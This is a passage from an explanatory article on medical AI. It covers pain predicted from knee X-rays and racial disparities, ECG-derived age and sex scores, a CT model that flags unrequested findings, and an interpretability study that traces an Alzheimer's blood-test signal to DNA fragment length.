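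Damage to soft tissue is one possible explanation. Cartilage and the menisci, the pads that cushion the joint, don't show up directly on an ordinary X-ray, but *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage*, by Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), reports that a network can infer damage to these tissues from an X-ray. A comparison in the knee pain paper counts against this explanation for the racial gap. About a fifth of the records had an MRI scan that radiologists had scored for damage to cartilage, menisci and bone marrow. In those records, the MRI scores explained 2% of the gap and the network's score explained 52%. However, the researchers had reduced the MRI scores to ten yes-or-no variables, so finer differences in the same tissues might still matter.

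Another possibility is the fine texture of the image. *Nomograms Based on X-Ray Radiomics for Predicting Pain Progression in Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) uses radiomics, which turns properties such as texture and shape into numbers. If one of those measurements explained the racial gap as well as the network does, researchers would have a feature they could name and test. No one appears to have identified such a measurement yet.

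Recent attempts to combine more kinds of data have not made pain easy to predict. *OA-MAP* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined MRI, X-rays and clinical records, and reached an AUROC of 0.80 for worsening joint structure but only 0.68 for worsening pain. *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also found structure much easier to predict. It calculates the difference between a patient's reported pain and the pain expected from their joint structure, and treats a large excess as a sign of a "pain-dominant" condition. If the structural measures miss real damage, some patients will get that label by mistake.

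The mismatch between pain and X-ray grade also appears outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients from Emory University's health system into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In the group whose pain was high for their grade, 54% of patients were Black, compared with 29% in the group with the most advanced joint damage. Patients in the high-pain group were also less likely to have a knee replacement, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The study did not test whether a network could use the X-rays to predict pain that the grades missed. Since the Emory collection links X-rays to pain scores and race, other researchers could use it to repeat the analysis of the racial gap.

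### When the label is cost

In an earlier case, the choice of label had the opposite effect. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill they were.

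Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. If one patient sees a specialist regularly and costs $10,000 a year, and an equally ill patient struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000, an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less help. Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this, because the error comes from using cost as the label for need.

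Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Two of the researchers, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, later worked on the knee study, where the convenient label was the radiologist's grade. Reported pain is closer to what patients want treated, but it is also a proxy if the aim is to measure joint damage. If stress makes one group's pain worse, a network trained on pain can learn to predict the effects of stress from any image feature associated with those effects.

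### From a pain score to an operation

Pierson and colleagues simulated what would happen if the network's score replaced the grade in decisions about knee replacement. Under the existing approach, they counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient reported severe pain and the grade was at least 3. They then used the network's score instead, with a cut-off that classed the same number of knees as severe. The share of Black patients' knees counted as potentially eligible rose from 11% to 22%.

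Pain is subjective, which could cast doubt on the network's result. Hill, Byrum and colleagues note that one person's score has to change by at least 20 points before the change is clearly more than measurement error. That is about twice the racial gap. But random error largely averages out across a group, and it makes pain harder to predict from an X-ray, so it can't have created the network's success. Systematic differences are more troubling, because if two groups describe the same sensation with different scores, a network that can distinguish the groups might learn the difference in how they answer.

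The simulated rule also changes what the second requirement does. The grade provided evidence of joint damage in addition to the patient's report of pain. The network's score predicts that same report, so both requirements now concern pain. However, the score comes from the X-ray alone and provides information about future pain that the current report does not.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, observe that Pierson and colleagues assume the cause is inside the knee without offering a causal explanation. They still defend using such an algorithm, even if it were more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, as long as the final decisions it helps clinicians make are fair. Clinicians would then have to know when the score is likely to be wrong.

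Surgery based on an unnamed signal would be hard to justify at present, because nobody has shown that patients with a low grade and a bad network score benefit from a new knee. The existing practice of using X-ray grades to decide on surgery also has weak support. Pierson and colleagues note that no trial had specifically shown that the benefit of surgery varies with how the knee looks on an X-ray. Withholding surgery has drawbacks too. Black patients in their data had lower odds of knee surgery and about twice the odds of taking opioids. The researchers call their analysis of access to surgery speculative and propose the score as an aid to doctors. A sensible next step would be to check whether, among people who have already had a knee replacement despite a low grade, those with worse network scores got more relief.

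### Telling people what the label was

A hospital could soon have two programs that are both described as measuring the severity of knee osteoarthritis. One kind helps doctors assign the standard grade. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* reports that such a program made doctors' grading more accurate and consistent. "Accurate" there means closer to the correct grade, so the program would not account for pain that the grade misses. A program like Pierson and colleagues' would often give a different answer. When they converted its score to the same five levels, it matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time.

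A surgeon can't interpret that disagreement without knowing what each program learned to predict. The paper calls the network's output an "algorithmic severity measure", which a surgeon could easily mistake for a measurement of damage. "Pain predicted from the X-ray" would be clearer. A full description would add that the network also learned to predict the grade and 18 other features scored by radiologists, which the researchers included to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. It would also state that no one knows which features the pain prediction is based on.

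Patients need to know that the score is a weak guide to any one person's pain. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote that the approach quantifies pain "much more accurately" than the standard grade. That is a fair comparison, but 84% of the variation in pain is still unexplained. A doctor who took a good score as evidence that a patient's knee doesn't really hurt would repeat the mistake the researchers set out to correct.

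## Sex, age and unrequested findings from heart tracings and CT scans

The knee network attracted attention because its score often differed from the radiologist's grade. Researchers have also become interested in cases where a network wrongly predicts a patient's age or sex from a heart tracing.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and shows the heartbeat from twelve angles, called leads.

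*Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) trained one network to predict sex and another to predict age, using ECGs from 499,727 patients of the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. On 275,056 other Mayo patients, the sex network had an AUROC of 0.97 and was right 90.4% of the time. The age network was off by 6.9 years on average, roughly half the error from guessing the average age every time. Other teams' networks have since reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97 for sex on ECGs from places outside their training data, so the signal is not limited to one hospital.

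Doctors already knew that, on average, women have faster heart rates than men and a shorter QRS duration, which is the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers. But when Attia and colleagues used QRS duration alone to predict sex, the AUROC was only 0.68, and the four other measurements they tried did worse. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* reports that a cardiologist could not confidently tell a patient's sex from an ECG. That study traced part of the predictive signal to how steeply the tallest spike of the heartbeat falls, although a simple model that included this slope still did worse than the network.

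### When the predicted age is wrong

Attia and colleagues suspected that some of the age errors reflected patients' health. They picked 100 patients at random from those with ECGs spanning at least 20 years. Patients whose predicted age was more than seven years above their real age were more likely to have high blood pressure, coronary disease or a weakly pumping heart.

One man had several heart attacks before he was 54, and his predicted age was well above his real one. He then received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and his predicted age fell to 50. When he was 60, after he had lost weight and stopped taking blood pressure and diabetes medicines, it fell below his real age. If the network measured only the age of the heart tissue, his predicted age should have been much lower after the transplant.

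Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, checked whether the errors predicted death. They trained a network on ECGs from more than a million patients in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. They then compared people whose "ECG age" was more than eight years above or below their real age with people whose ECG age was closer. The table gives hazard ratios, adjusted for age and sex. A hazard ratio of 1.79 means people in that group died at 1.79 times the rate of the comparison group.

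| Patients tested | ECG age over 8 years too high | ECG age over 8 years too low |
|---|---|---|
| 218,169 from Minas Gerais | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| About 14,000 public servants | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| 1,631 with Chagas disease, an infection that can damage the heart | 2.42 | 0.89 (not significant) |
| 80,679 from Minas Gerais with normal ECGs | 1.53 | 0.66 |

The last row matters most to a clinic, because a doctor looking at those tracings would have found nothing wrong. It is also the least certain. Among public servants with normal ECGs, the hazard ratio for a high ECG age was 1.49 after adjustment for blood pressure, diabetes and smoking, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 2.43, which includes the possibility of no extra risk. Any extra risk to one person is also small. About 13 in 1,000 Minas Gerais patients with normal ECGs died during the study, and a rate 1.53 times as high would be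 about 20 in 1,000.

ECG age is also easy to misread for a statistical reason. A network that learns by minimising squared errors tends to guess towards the average age of the people it trained on. If the relationship is a straight line, its typical output is

predicted age = average age + *R*² × (real age − average age),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in age that the network accounts for. In Attia and colleagues' data the average age was 58.6 and *R*² was 0.7, so the formula gives a typical 30-year-old an ECG age of about 39 and a typical 80-year-old one of about 74. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age* reports the same pattern in a network trained on 292,484 people without significant heart disease.

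A clinic that passed on the raw figure would tell many healthy young adults that their hearts were old, and would reassure some older people without good reason. It should instead compare each patient with others of the same age. Lima and colleagues adjusted for age, so the model's tendency to predict ages close to the average probably doesn't explain their results.

### A woman's ECG that looks male

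In *Deep neural networks reveal novel sex-specific electrocardiographic features relevant for mortality risk*, Siegersma, van de Leur and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 131,673 normal ECGs to identify people's sex. It misclassified 11% of people, and their risk of death was 1.4 times that of the people it classified correctly. In men, heart rate accounted for 41% of the link between misclassification and death. Since women's hearts beat faster on average, the network may have classified some men as female because illness had raised their heart rates.

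Sau, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues (2025) used a continuous score instead of classing each prediction of sex as right or wrong. They used 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,538 patients at a Boston hospital, half of them for training, and then tested the network on 42,386 ECGs from UK Biobank volunteers. The AUROC for sex was 0.94 in Boston and 0.97 in UK Biobank.

The network's output is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose 0 stands for female and 1 for male. The sex discordance score is the distance between the output and the patient's recorded sex, so a woman with an output of 0.3 has a score of 0.3, and a man with the same output has a score of 0.7. The table gives hazard ratios for cardiovascular death as the score rises, with margins of error:

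| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Boston outpatients with normal ECGs | 1.78 (1.18–2.70) | 1.00 (0.63–1.58) |
| UK Biobank | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) | 0.98 (0.80–1.20) |

Judging from the margins of error, the difference between women and men falls just short of statistical significance in each dataset, but the two datasets together make it fairly convincing. The 2022 study still gives some reason for doubt, because it examined deaths from any cause and found a link in men as well, so a man with a mismatched ECG should not be told that the mismatch is harmless.

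*Sex related cardiovascular risk is non-dichotomous* (Sau, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference the year before, reported hazard ratios in women of 1.21 for later heart failure and 1.32 for a later heart attack. Adjusting for age and body size, women with higher scores had a heavier left ventricle (the main pumping chamber), larger heart chambers, more muscle and less body fat. The score was also associated with genetic variants near two genes that earlier research had linked to heart size and sex hormones.

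These findings make the score more credible but also harder to explain to a patient. More muscle and less fat usually count as healthy, and endurance training enlarges the heart. A doctor who sees a high score would have to work out whether the patient is an athlete or has a heart enlarged by disease.

### Would the score reduce inequality?

Fu Siong Ng of Imperial College London, the senior researcher, says in the college's announcement (Rey, *AI model reads ECGs to identify female patients at higher risk*) that many of the women the model identified were at higher risk than the average man. He believes wide use of the model may reduce gender differences in cardiac care. Doctors and the public tend to think of heart disease as a man's problem, although women in the UK are twice as likely to die of coronary heart disease as of breast cancer. A score that picks out women at high risk could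 get them treated sooner.

Better detection may not be enough. In the same announcement, Sonya Babu-Narayan of the British Heart Foundation, which funded the research, points out that women are less likely than men to receive recommended treatments even after the right diagnosis. The score could also harm women who score low, if doctors take a typically female ECG as a reason not to worry.

A single threshold would flag some groups of women more than others. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) built a similar scale, from 0 (most female) to 1 (most male), using the ECGs of 754,761 patients in North Carolina. Women aged 18 to 29 averaged 0.20, and women aged 60 and over averaged 0.30. Black women averaged 0.28 and Hispanic women 0.21. It is unclear whether these differences match differences in risk.

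Karabayir and colleagues also define a "sex discordance index", which they describe as the difference between a patient's recorded sex and the sex predicted from the ECG. But their formula measures how far the ECG prediction is from the middle of the scale, and doesn't use recorded sex. Two hospitals could therefore mean different things by a patient's "discordance" if one followed the description and the other the formula.

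A real association may still be of little use for predicting an individual woman's outcome. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic ‘sex discrepancy’ as a predictor of atrial fibrillation recurrence* (Pantelidis, Charitakis and Oikonomou, 2025) discusses a study by Park and colleagues of patients who had catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop atrial fibrillation. Atrial fibrillation returned more often in women whose ECG a network had classified as male (hazard ratio 1.42), but the classification made no difference in men (1.01).

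But the network's output had a C-index of only about 0.535 in women. The C-index is a version of AUROC for events that happen over time, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The width of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, did about as well at 0.538. Women with mismatched ECGs also had wider atria, so the mismatch may be an indirect sign of something doctors can already measure with ultrasound.

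These studies of the sex score all used existing records, and no trial appears to have reported whether giving doctors the score improves patients' health. Rey wrote that the Imperial team would test the score in National Health Service (NHS) trials planned for late 2025, alongside AIRE, a related model that predicts disease from ECGs. Wilkinson (2026), in *‘Superhuman’ AI tool could fast-track heart disease diagnosis from a routine ECG*, reports that an Imperial tool is now on trial with NHS patients, but that tool tests for heart failure and valve disease. The review *Cardiovascular risk prediction in women* calls the sex discordance score an emerging tool that still needs validation.

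### What a mismatch could reveal

Attia and colleagues listed hormone use and transgender status among the possible reasons for a mismatch between predicted and recorded sex. Adel, Sang and colleagues later ran the same network on ECGs from transgender patients at Mayo (*Artificial intelligence evaluation of electrocardiographic characteristics and interval changes in transgender patients*, 2024). On the network's scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male), transgender women averaged 0.84 before hormone therapy and 0.59 after starting it. Transgender men averaged 0.16 before and 0.41 after. Among the 46 transgender women with ECGs from both periods, the average also fell, from 0.88 to 0.59.

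An ECG could therefore hint at treatment that a patient has not mentioned, much as one retinal photograph revealed a difference between recorded and genetic sex. But a mismatch between predicted and recorded sex would usually be the network's error. Adel and colleagues put transgender people at 1.4% of the US population, which would be 14 in a clinic of 1,000 patients. The network misclassifies the sex of about 10% of patients, or nearly 100 of the other 986. Even if the ECGs of all 14 conflicted with their records, they would account for only about one in eight mismatches. Guessing from a mismatch that a patient is transgender could also harm the patient, whether or not the guess is right.

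The sex discordance score also depends on the sex entered in the patient's record. Suppose the model's output for a transgender woman on hormones is 0.59. Her score is 0.59 if staff have recorded her as female and 0.41 if they have recorded her as male. Because Sau and colleagues found extra risk only in women, the same tracing could lead to a warning only if she is recorded as female. Nobody has shown whether she should get that warning. Adel and colleagues advise doctors to be careful with any tool validated only in people who are not transgender.

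Attia and colleagues suggested that large studies could use ECGs to check the sex that staff had entered. At 90% accuracy, most of the flagged entries would probably be correct. In a hospital, staff would question a tenth of patients about their sex because of a computer's mistake.

### Looking for diseases the scan was not for

An ECG age at least comes from a heart test and tells the patient something about the heart. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes a more ambitious model, Percival. It examines CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body, and looks for conditions other than the one the doctor ordered the scan for.

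*Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* describes Percival, a model trained on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients, each scan paired with its written report. One network turns the scan into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the report. Training makes the two lists more alike when the scan and report match and less alike when they don't. Developers don't have to specify the diseases in advance, so the model can learn signs that nobody set out to find.

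Percival found traces of atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease in scans. It also flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than TotalSegmentator, but that comparison isn't very demanding because TotalSegmentator was designed to outline organs and bones. A hospital would learn more from a comparison with radiologists reading the same scans. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its developers hope to test it for regular use early in 2027.

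Searching for many diseases at once produces more false alarms. Suppose a model checks each scan for 20 conditions and wrongly flags each one in 5% of people who don't have it. If the errors are independent, 64% of people with none of the conditions would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a hospital should measure it before using such a model.

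### "Report only what is validated and actionable"

Doctors were dealing with unrequested results long before AI. A scan for a kidney stone may show a lump in the lung, and a genetic test for a child's epilepsy may reveal a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. Ethicists call these incidental findings if they turn up by chance and secondary findings if someone looked for them. Percival's findings would be secondary because the hospital chooses to run it. Using it on every scan would amount to a screening programme, and doctors normally expect evidence that screening helps people before it begins.

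Finding more disease can harm patients. After South Korean clinics began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Most of the extra patients had tumours that would never have made them ill, and many had their thyroids removed. This is called overdiagnosis, and it differs from a false alarm because the patients do have the disease.

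Some people also prefer not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine gives everyone a right to information collected about their health, but requires doctors to respect the wishes of people who don't want it. Geneticists have argued over how far to respect those wishes. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome also check 56 genes linked to serious conditions that doctors can often prevent or treat. The recommendation gave patients no way to decline the extra check, but the college added an opt-out the next year after objections.

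A common compromise is to report only findings that are validated and actionable. "Validated" means here that the result holds up in new patients like this one, with known error rates, and "actionable" means that someone can do something about it that is likely to help. Applied to the signals above, the rule gives these results:

| Finding | Validated? | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|
| ECG age far above real age | For groups of patients, but less securely when the ECG looks normal | Only by checking the usual risk factors |
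| High sex discordance score in a woman | Linked to risk in two sets of existing records | Perhaps, through closer monitoring, but no trial has shown a benefit |
| Predicted sex | Yes, with about 10% errors | No |
| Percival flag for pancreatic cancer | Not yet tested in a clinic | Yes, if doctors can confirm it early enough |

None of them passes both tests today. That seems right for predicted sex, but the cancer flag is harder to judge, because ignoring a warning of pancreatic cancer over incomplete paperwork on the model would be difficult to defend. The rule only covers what to tell the patient, though, so a hospital can still check. A radiologist can easily look at the same scan again and contact the patient only if they see something. This doesn't work when people can't see the sign, which may be true of traces of kidney disease in a CT scan. Someone then has to ask the patient for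 a blood test and explain why, so the model needs good supporting evidence first.

Another objection is that information can be valuable even when doctors cannot act on it. Some people with a parent who has Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, take the genetic test to plan their lives. But that test is close to certain, while a hazard ratio of 1.3 is no basis for deciding when to retire or whether to have children. Accuracy matters more when a patient wants information for its own sake, because no later test or treatment will correct a mistake.

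A patient might reply that the scan is of their own body and that doctors have no business filtering it. That is a good reason to answer patients who ask, with the uncertainty explained, but a weaker reason to send every score to everyone, including people who would rather not know.

The rule might also prolong the neglect that Sau and colleagues want to correct. If researchers have paid too little attention to women's hearts, waiting for more research could leave women at risk for years. The best response is to run the trial soon. In the meantime, doctors can check blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking in women generally. These checks don't require a neural network, and they would also reach women whose ECGs look typically female.

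## Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood

A radiologist can check some of Percival's warnings by looking at the scan again, but nobody can check a model that way when it detects Alzheimer's disease from millions of DNA fragments in a blood sample. In January 2026, researchers from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Prima Mente, which builds models of human biology, tried to find out what such a model relies on. They describe the work in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

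Dying cells release DNA fragments, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes cut it mostly in the gaps between them. Each spool holds about 147 base pairs (the paired letters of the genetic code), and the link to the next spool adds about 20, so the most common fragments are about 167 base pairs long. Some of the letters also carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which help to control which genes are active. The pattern of tags, called methylation, differs between cell types, so it can indicate whether a fragment came from a neuron or a white blood cell, for example.

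Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, processes both the letters and the tags. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025), the largest version has 7 billion weights, and its training data contained 1.9 trillion letters and tags. It learned mainly by predicting the next item in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word.

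To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines Pleiades' representations of a person's DNA fragments, first within each region of the genome and then across regions. The team trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of the disease. The team expected methylation to be the main signal and used only fragments from regions where methylation differs between relevant cell types.

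### From probes to nine features

Goodfire's researchers started with probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes could accurately predict a fragment's length and methylation, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. The length result is unsurprising, since a longer fragment gives the model a longer sequence to process. As with race in chest X-rays, this result also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

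The researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features of which few are active at once. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents one DNA fragment, the autoencoder computes roughly

*f* = largest entries of (*Wx* + *b*), with all others set to zero

copy of *x* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the copy as close to *x* as possible. Because only a few entries of *f* can be active at once, the copies are most accurate when each entry, called a feature, represents a pattern that occurs in many fragments. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by comparing its activity with known properties of the fragments. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on cell-free DNA from Pleiades' original training data, so it did not learn the features from the patients' diagnoses.

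The third step, gradient attribution, estimates how much each feature contributes to the disease score:

contribution ≈ activity of the feature × change in the score per unit of activity

If a feature has an activity of 2, and a tiny increase in that activity raises the score at a rate of 0.3 per unit, its estimated contribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

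This is better evidence of use than a probe result, because it follows the calculation through to the output. But the estimate assumes that the rate stays the same down to zero activity, which is often untrue in a neural network. Removing the features and measuring the change would be a more direct test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team removed the main signals to study weaker ones, but neither account gives figures for how far accuracy fell.

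The nine features might also partly track methylation. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that less methylated fragments are generally shorter, so a feature can correlate with length partly because it responds to methylation.

### Testing fragment length without the model

If fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, a simple classifier should be able to use it without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, such as the average length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that it selected in at least 90 of the resamples. They then calculated the score with a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement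 by a weight and adds up the results.

The researchers call this distillation, which usually means training a small model to copy a large model's outputs. But this classifier learned from the patients' diagnoses, so it tests whether fragment length predicts the disease, just as the measurements of retinal photographs tested which features differ between the sexes. It doesn't confirm how Pleiades reaches its answers.

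With 2,478 candidate measurements and only 81 people, about 124 measurements would differ between patients and controls by chance alone at the usual 5% significance level. Resampling offers limited protection, because a measurement that separates these 81 people by chance will also tend to separate groups drawn from them. The stronger test used 25 people from OPTIMA, an older Oxford study of memory and ageing, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

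| Information in the simple classifier | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### What 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to excellent. In such a small test, one person's score can change the result a lot. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a control, and a single patient whose score fell from the highest to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 0.08.

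Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than methylation or cell type. The data support this but don't establish it, because the interval for methylation reaches 0.79, slightly above the result for fragment length. If the errors in the two figures were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Testing both classifiers on the same people might narrow that interval somewhat. The evidence that methylation adds anything to fragment length is even weaker, since combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.06.

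We can be more confident that the fragment-length classifier does better than chance in these two groups, because the interval for its AUROC excludes 0.5. Estimating that AUROC to within 0.05 would take roughly 380 people instead of 25.

The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, another disorder in which neurons die. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. They suggest the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is evidence against the signal being a general sign of brain degeneration, but it could also occur if the classifier had learned something about how staff collected the Alzheimer's samples. A stronger test would use patients with each disease from the same clinics, with all blood handled the same way.

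### Short fragments and slow laboratories

The researchers warn that their methods show which features a model relies on, but not whether those features come from the disease or are artefacts of how staff collected the data. Fragment length is particularly vulnerable to such artefacts. According to Liu and colleagues, it can change with the type of blood tube and the time before processing. In one common type of tube, a delay lets white blood cells add their own DNA to the sample. Eating also affects fragment length. The share of short fragments rises within 30 minutes of a meal and falls below its usual level after two hours. If patients tended to give blood after breakfast and controls before it, a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by whether they had eaten.

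The team took some precautions. In the training group, patients and controls were of similar age and sex, which matters because *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that fragment sizes change with age. The team also replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. If a delay made all of someone's fragments 5 base pairs longer, the ranks for average length would stay the same. But white blood cells may add more DNA to some regions than to others, so ranking might not remove the whole effect.

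Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns*, found that delayed processing produces long fragments of 1,000 to 4,000 base pairs, while the excess of fragments under 145 base pairs in some cancer patients was real. Goodfire's classifier relied disproportionately on the share of very short fragments, so a delay is a less likely explanation for its signal. However, Berman and colleagues think the short fragments came from inflammation or another whole-body response rather than a process specific to cancer. If that is also true in Alzheimer's, the signal could be real but reveal little about the brain.

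Eyeliner in an eye photograph was easy to recognise as a likely confounder once StylEx had identified it. Here the researchers have named the signal, but no one can tell from the name alone whether to suspect it of being a confounder.

### How new is the signal?

Other researchers had already noticed unusual DNA fragment lengths in Alzheimer's patients. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at the usual peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (2025) also mentions differences in fragmentation as a possible diagnostic sign. Goodfire's researchers therefore overstate when they say the literature had not linked Alzheimer's to fragment length, though they can fairly say that nobody had explored the idea systematically.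 The earlier finding supports their result, because it makes it less likely that the pattern in the Oxford data arose by chance.

The companies' descriptions of the result also differ. The research report calls it "an early proof-of-concept", while Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A potential investor or patient who read only the second description would not learn that the independent test included 25 people.

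### Larger studies in 2026

Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way, but no such test of the 11-measurement classifier appears to have been published by early December 2026. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. GEN also gives Pleiades a "success rate" of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but does not say whether this is accuracy, AUROC or something else, so the figure can't show how much of the full model's performance fragment length explains.

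*Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest large study, and it examined DNA fragments from 1,576 people. The team built a classifier for liver disease and tested it on a separate group of 221. They also saw changes in people with neurodegenerative diseases, but had too few cases to build a classifier for each of those conditions, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026). The study makes it more plausible that fragments carry information about chronic disease. It also means a test for Alzheimer's would have to work in older people with several other illnesses, many of which may alter their fragments too.

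*Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* (Pollard, Miller and colleagues, August 2026) supports the rival signal, methylation. The researchers searched 137 blood samples for DNA with the methylation patterns of particular types of neuron. In people with Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment, 22% of the fragments they could classify resembled DNA from cortical neurons, compared with 7% in healthy people. This measure alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95, and combining it with measures for two other types of neuron gave 0.999.

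These figures are hard to reconcile with Goodfire's 0.55 for methylation. Pollard and colleagues used a different sequencing method and different regions of the genome, which may explain part of the gap. But they fitted and tested their final classifiers within one collection of samples, whereas Goodfire tested on a second group. The people with a disease were also nearly eight years older on average than the healthy ones, and the supplier could not say where their blood was drawn.

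One of their own results suggests a problem of this kind. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys motor neurons, while Parkinson's destroys dopamine-producing neurons. Yet the measure for dopamine-producing neurons separated ALS patients from healthy people better than the measure for motor neurons did (0.99 against 0.92). Something other than the death of one type of neuron must have differed between the sick and healthy samples. It could be a general effect of illness, or a difference in age or sample handling.

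Any new test will also have to compete with existing ones. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first, cleared in May 2025, compares the amounts of two proteins that doctors already know are linked to the plaques and tangles the disease produces in the brain.

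### Must doctors know what a signal is before they trust it?

Suppose a large study confirmed that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's, but nobody worked out how. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors could still be right to use such a model. He points out that medicine often lacks the detailed knowledge of causes that people expect medical experts to use when explaining a decision. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood.

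Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that developers should test a model on the exact decision it will inform, compare it with the alternatives in trials that measure patients' health, and limit its use to that decision.

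London gives the example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated people with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals tended to send those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The network was right about who would die under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger. London's remedy is to define and test the intended use. Critics can reply that people noticed the danger only because a more transparent model had revealed the rule about asthma. A well-designed trial might also have caught the danger, but possibly after some patients had been harmed.

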